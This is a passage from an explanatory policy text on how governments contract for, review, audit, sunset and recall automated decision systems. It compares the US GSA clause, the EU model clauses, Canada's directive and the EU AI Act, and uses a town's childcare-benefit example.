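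Logs are another weak point. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the clause leaves metadata and logs out of its definition of data outputs, so the right to export government data may not cover them. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a system that works through intermediate steps must provide a summary of the steps it records, including in an audit trail. This requirement helps while the service lasts, but an agency that wants full logs after it ends should ask for them in the contract.

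The terms may still change. GSA issued the clause before formal rulemaking, and another round of public comment is due (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

In Europe, buyers can attach the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) to their contracts. The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission calls them a working document rather than an official position. They require technical documentation that covers the main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them. The supplier keeps the logs under its control throughout the contract and hands them over at the end. The buyer owns the data it provides, including any labels the supplier adds, and can ask for the latest version at any time.

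The buyer may also audit the supplier once a year, and again after a substantial modification, and may publish the conclusions. The buyer pays for the auditor. It also reimburses the supplier's reasonable costs unless the audit finds that the supplier broke the agreement. The form for describing the system can also be used for software that does not count as AI under EU law, which is useful for many benefits agencies. Lena's town could use the clauses for its averaging program, while the GSA clause covers only language models.

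| What the buyer needs | M-25-22 | GSA clause | EU model clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its data | Terms on portability | Export in open or standard formats | Handover on request in a common format |
| Logs | No specific term | Not clearly covered by the export right | Handover at the end of the contract |
| The model | Rights to what the supplier produces under the contract, as one possible protection | Ownership of custom developments; the supplier keeps the base model | No general right to the model |
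| Notice of retirement | No fixed period | Five business days after the model company's notice | None |
| An exit plan | Details settled once the agency decides to leave | Support for migration, then deletion | None |

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls the European clauses "primarily an empty regulatory shell". For example, the article on accuracy refers to an annex that contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. Buyers without the expertise to fill in the annexes will have to copy a standard or accept what the supplier proposes, while those who have it probably did not need the clauses. He also fears that public bodies will think they have dealt with the risks because they attached the clauses.

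His criticism is convincing for accuracy, transparency and human oversight, where most of the important terms are in the annexes. It applies less to logs, audits and the buyer's own data, because those clauses already state who must do what. Even there, the buyer has to add the missing exit plan and notice period. Sanchez-Graells would go further and have an independent authority approve purchases of AI, which would help weak buyers but would also let the authority delay improvements.

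### Reviews, expiry, audits and recall

A contract gives an agency the power to change a system, but the agency may choose not to use it. Four legal devices deal with that problem, and they differ most in what happens if everybody does nothing:

| Device | What sets it off | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic reassessment | A date, or a change in the system | The agency | The system keeps running |
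| Expiry clause | A date | The legislature or council | The permission to use the system ends |
| Audit | A timetable, a complaint or an auditor's choice | The auditor, then the agency | The findings stay in a report |
| Recall or withdrawal | Evidence of danger or illegality | The supplier, or a regulator | The system keeps running |

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess automated systems before putting them into service and to reassess them periodically. The department answers a questionnaire about the system's likely effects, which assigns it one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review and a human final decision. The department publishes the results, and must review and update them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The schedule ensures that systems are reviewed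 even if nobody has complained about them. Its weakness is that departments assess their own systems, and staff who give unfavourable answers create more work for themselves.

An expiry clause, also called a sunset clause, requires a decision to continue the automation rather than a decision to stop it. Suppose the council allows automatic refusals for three years. If it does not vote to renew the permission, staff must decide every refusal themselves. The clause should end only the automation and not the childcare benefit, because otherwise a missed vote would take help away from the families the clause was meant to protect.

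An expiry date is a believable threat only if the system could be switched off. The town handles 3,000 applications a year, and at half an hour each, its staff could decide them all by hand in 1,500 hours, roughly one full-time job. No legislature could switch off the calculation of Universal Credit, which produces millions of awards a month, so members would renew the permission whatever they thought of the system. For a system of that size, an expiry date works better on one function that inspectors can do without, such as a fraud score.

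Audits provide evidence that the agency may not have wanted to collect, but an auditor who can only recommend changes depends on someone else to make them. A recommendation may change little. When the Australian ombudsman made one on aged-care assessments, for example, the department merely "noted" it. A statute could require the agency to publish a dated reply, and could also empower the auditor to suspend the disputed function if the harm is serious.

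A recall takes an unsafe product out of service. A car owner can usually borrow another car for a week, but an agency whose benefits system is recalled needs an older version or enough trained staff to keep paying people. A regulator's power to order a recall is therefore of little use if the agency has never practised working without the system.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act combines several of these devices for high-risk systems. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, from *deployers*, who use one in their work. Its main duties relevant to revision are:

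| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Keeps technical documentation current, and available for ten years after the system goes on the market | Uses the system according to its instructions |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging; keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can override and stop it | Assigns trained people with the authority to do so |
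| Changes | Repeats the conformity assessment after a substantial modification | Takes on a provider's duties if it makes such a modification itself |
| Monitoring | Collects data on performance after sale; corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls a system that breaks the rules | Monitors the system; if it may be dangerous, suspends use and informs the provider |

Lena's panel met about six months after her refusal, so a town that deleted its logs as soon as the law allowed might have had none left to show the panel. The minimum period for keeping logs is better suited to investigating technical faults than to hearing appeals.

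The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as public benefits, credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives suppliers time to prepare, but an agency that signs a five-year contract now could go more than a year without the Act's protection. It can write the same duties into the contract, as the European model clauses largely do.

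Two of the Act's rules may discourage revision. The 2024 text exempts a system already on the market when the duties begin until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Until then, an agency can save effort by leaving an old model unchanged. Under the second rule, an agency that substantially modifies a supplier's system becomes a provider and must produce the documents and assessments required of one. It might reasonably ask the supplier to make the change instead, which makes it more dependent on that supplier. Both rules have a sensible purpose, because rewriting every old system at once would be impractical and someone must be responsible for a new design.

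A regulator could reduce these effects by publishing examples of changes that do not count as substantial. An agency could also list expected revisions in its initial assessment, because planned changes do not trigger a new assessment.

iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that Australia is preparing its own rules and that the Attorney-General will lead the work. If the new framework relies on departments to assess themselves, it will not fix the main problem in the aged-care case, which was that nobody outside the department could check the tool. The framework's definition of automated decision-making also matters, because a law limited to AI might have missed the Robodebt scheme, which went wrong through simple arithmetic on people's incomes.

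### Almada's remedies and his objection to futureproofing

Marco Almada suggests several ways to weaken interpretive entrenchment once a system is in service. Regulators could require suppliers to run a quality management process, with written procedures for finding faults and keeping the software in line with the law. They could force the recall of systems that pose unacceptable risks and nobody can repair. They could also set up pools of knowledge about old technologies, so that people can still change a program after its authors retire or die.

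The knowledge pool is his most distinctive proposal, and probably the cheapest. The French family benefits fund, for example, depends on programs written in COBOL, which few young programmers learn. Ten agencies with similar systems could jointly pay five retired specialists for two days a month each. At £600 a day, this would cost £72,000 a year, or £7,200 per agency. The specialists could answer questions, teach younger staff and record why odd pieces of code exist. A pool can preserve knowledge of a language and of common designs, but each agency still has to explain its own exceptions.

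Almada also criticises the ideal of *futureproof* law. Legislators who want a law to last often specify a result rather than a technology, so that the law still applies when the technology changes. But such a law can also entrench the present regulators' interests. For example, a statute requiring every fraud-detection system "to minimise overpayments, by whatever method" would outlast any particular model, and would keep prioritising overpayments over underpayments long after voters had come to see the two as equally serious.

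He proposes giving later generations ways to reopen the law itself, for instance through stronger oversight of lawmaking, wider public participation or the courts. He doubts that designers can build in the preferences of people who do not yet exist. This doubt is a reason to prefer requirements such as modular code and good records, which a later government can use to pursue aims that today's designers do not share. But these requirements also reflect a judgement about what matters, and later generations may consider them a waste of money.

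### Why agencies stop using systems

*Automating Public Services* (2022), by Joanna Redden and colleagues, documents 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. The reasons included agencies' own doubts about whether a system worked, legal challenges, critical reporting and campaigns by civil society groups, often in combination.

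*The Fall of an Algorithm* examined 40 cases in which public or private organisations abandoned an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. It describes six phases, which can repeat: people discover a harm, work out its cause, publicise it and argue with the organisation, which then decides what to do and shuts the system down. The process can stall early if outsiders have no access to the system, because they can't work out what caused the harm. Audit rights and published records matter most at that point.

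These studies show that public bodies can withdraw systems, including some that are already in service. They cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers looked for systems that had ended and did not follow a group of systems from the start. They also cannot show which pressures work. Suppose that 30 of 60 cancelled systems had faced a lawsuit. Whether the lawsuits made a difference depends on the systems that survived:

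| | Survivors that faced a lawsuit | Share cancelled after a lawsuit | Share cancelled without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 30 of 600 | 30 of 60 (50%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| Second possibility | 300 of 600 | 30 of 330 (9%) | 30 of 330 (9%) |

Anyone who studied only the 60 cancelled systems would see the same figures in both rows. Even in the first row, lawyers may have chosen to challenge the systems that were already failing.

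Collections of this kind also favour systems that attracted publicity. They may miss an agency that quietly lets a contract lapse, and an agency's stated reason for cancelling may be more flattering than the real one. A study of cancellations also leaves out successful revisions, such as those to the American kidney formula, the payday rule in Universal Credit and the French risk score, which all changed while the service around them continued. These cases suggest that a court, a professional body and an agency's own statisticians can each bring about a revision, but a few well-documented examples do not show which route an agency should rely on.

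To compare the routes, researchers would need to list all systems in use in a given year and record every lawsuit, audit, complaint and change over the following years. A complete public register would make this possible.

### The cost of reviews, and reviews that approve everything

Suppliers complain that special public-sector terms cost too much. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that a June draft of the American clause departed from commercial practice. The coalition has an interest in lighter rules because it represents companies that would have to do the extra work. Its objection still matters for revisability, because agencies will have fewer companies to switch to if strict terms drive smaller suppliers away. Mondaq reports that GSA later narrowed the clause and strengthened suppliers' rights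 to their existing products, though the clause still overrides their commercial terms.

Agencies face a similar cost problem with their own reviews. If an agency has 40 systems and a thorough review of each costs £15,000, reviewing them all every year would cost £600,000. Reviewing the eight with the most serious effects every year and the other 32 every four years would mean 16 reviews a year, at a cost of £240,000. But a fault in a supposedly minor system could then go unnoticed for almost four years, so complaints and changes in the law should be able to bring a review forward.

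An agency with a fixed budget may also make each review shallower, until the same manager is just signing the same form every January. This happens partly because a refusal would mean finding money for a replacement. The problem can show up in the record of past reviews. If one system in ten needed a change and the reviewers always noticed, the chance of 40 approvals in a row would be only about 1.5% (0.9 to the power of 40). An agency with such a record either has unusually good systems or is no longer checking them properly.

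Reviews would work better with a reviewer whose budget does not depend on the system and a short statement, written before the review starts, of which findings would lead to a change. A target for the number of changes would be a poor substitute, because reviewers would meet it with trivial edits. For example, the town might decide in December to reconsider the averaging period if more than 5% of refused parents had lost a job in the previous six months. If the figure in January is 8%, the manager can still recommend keeping the rule, but has to explain why to the council.
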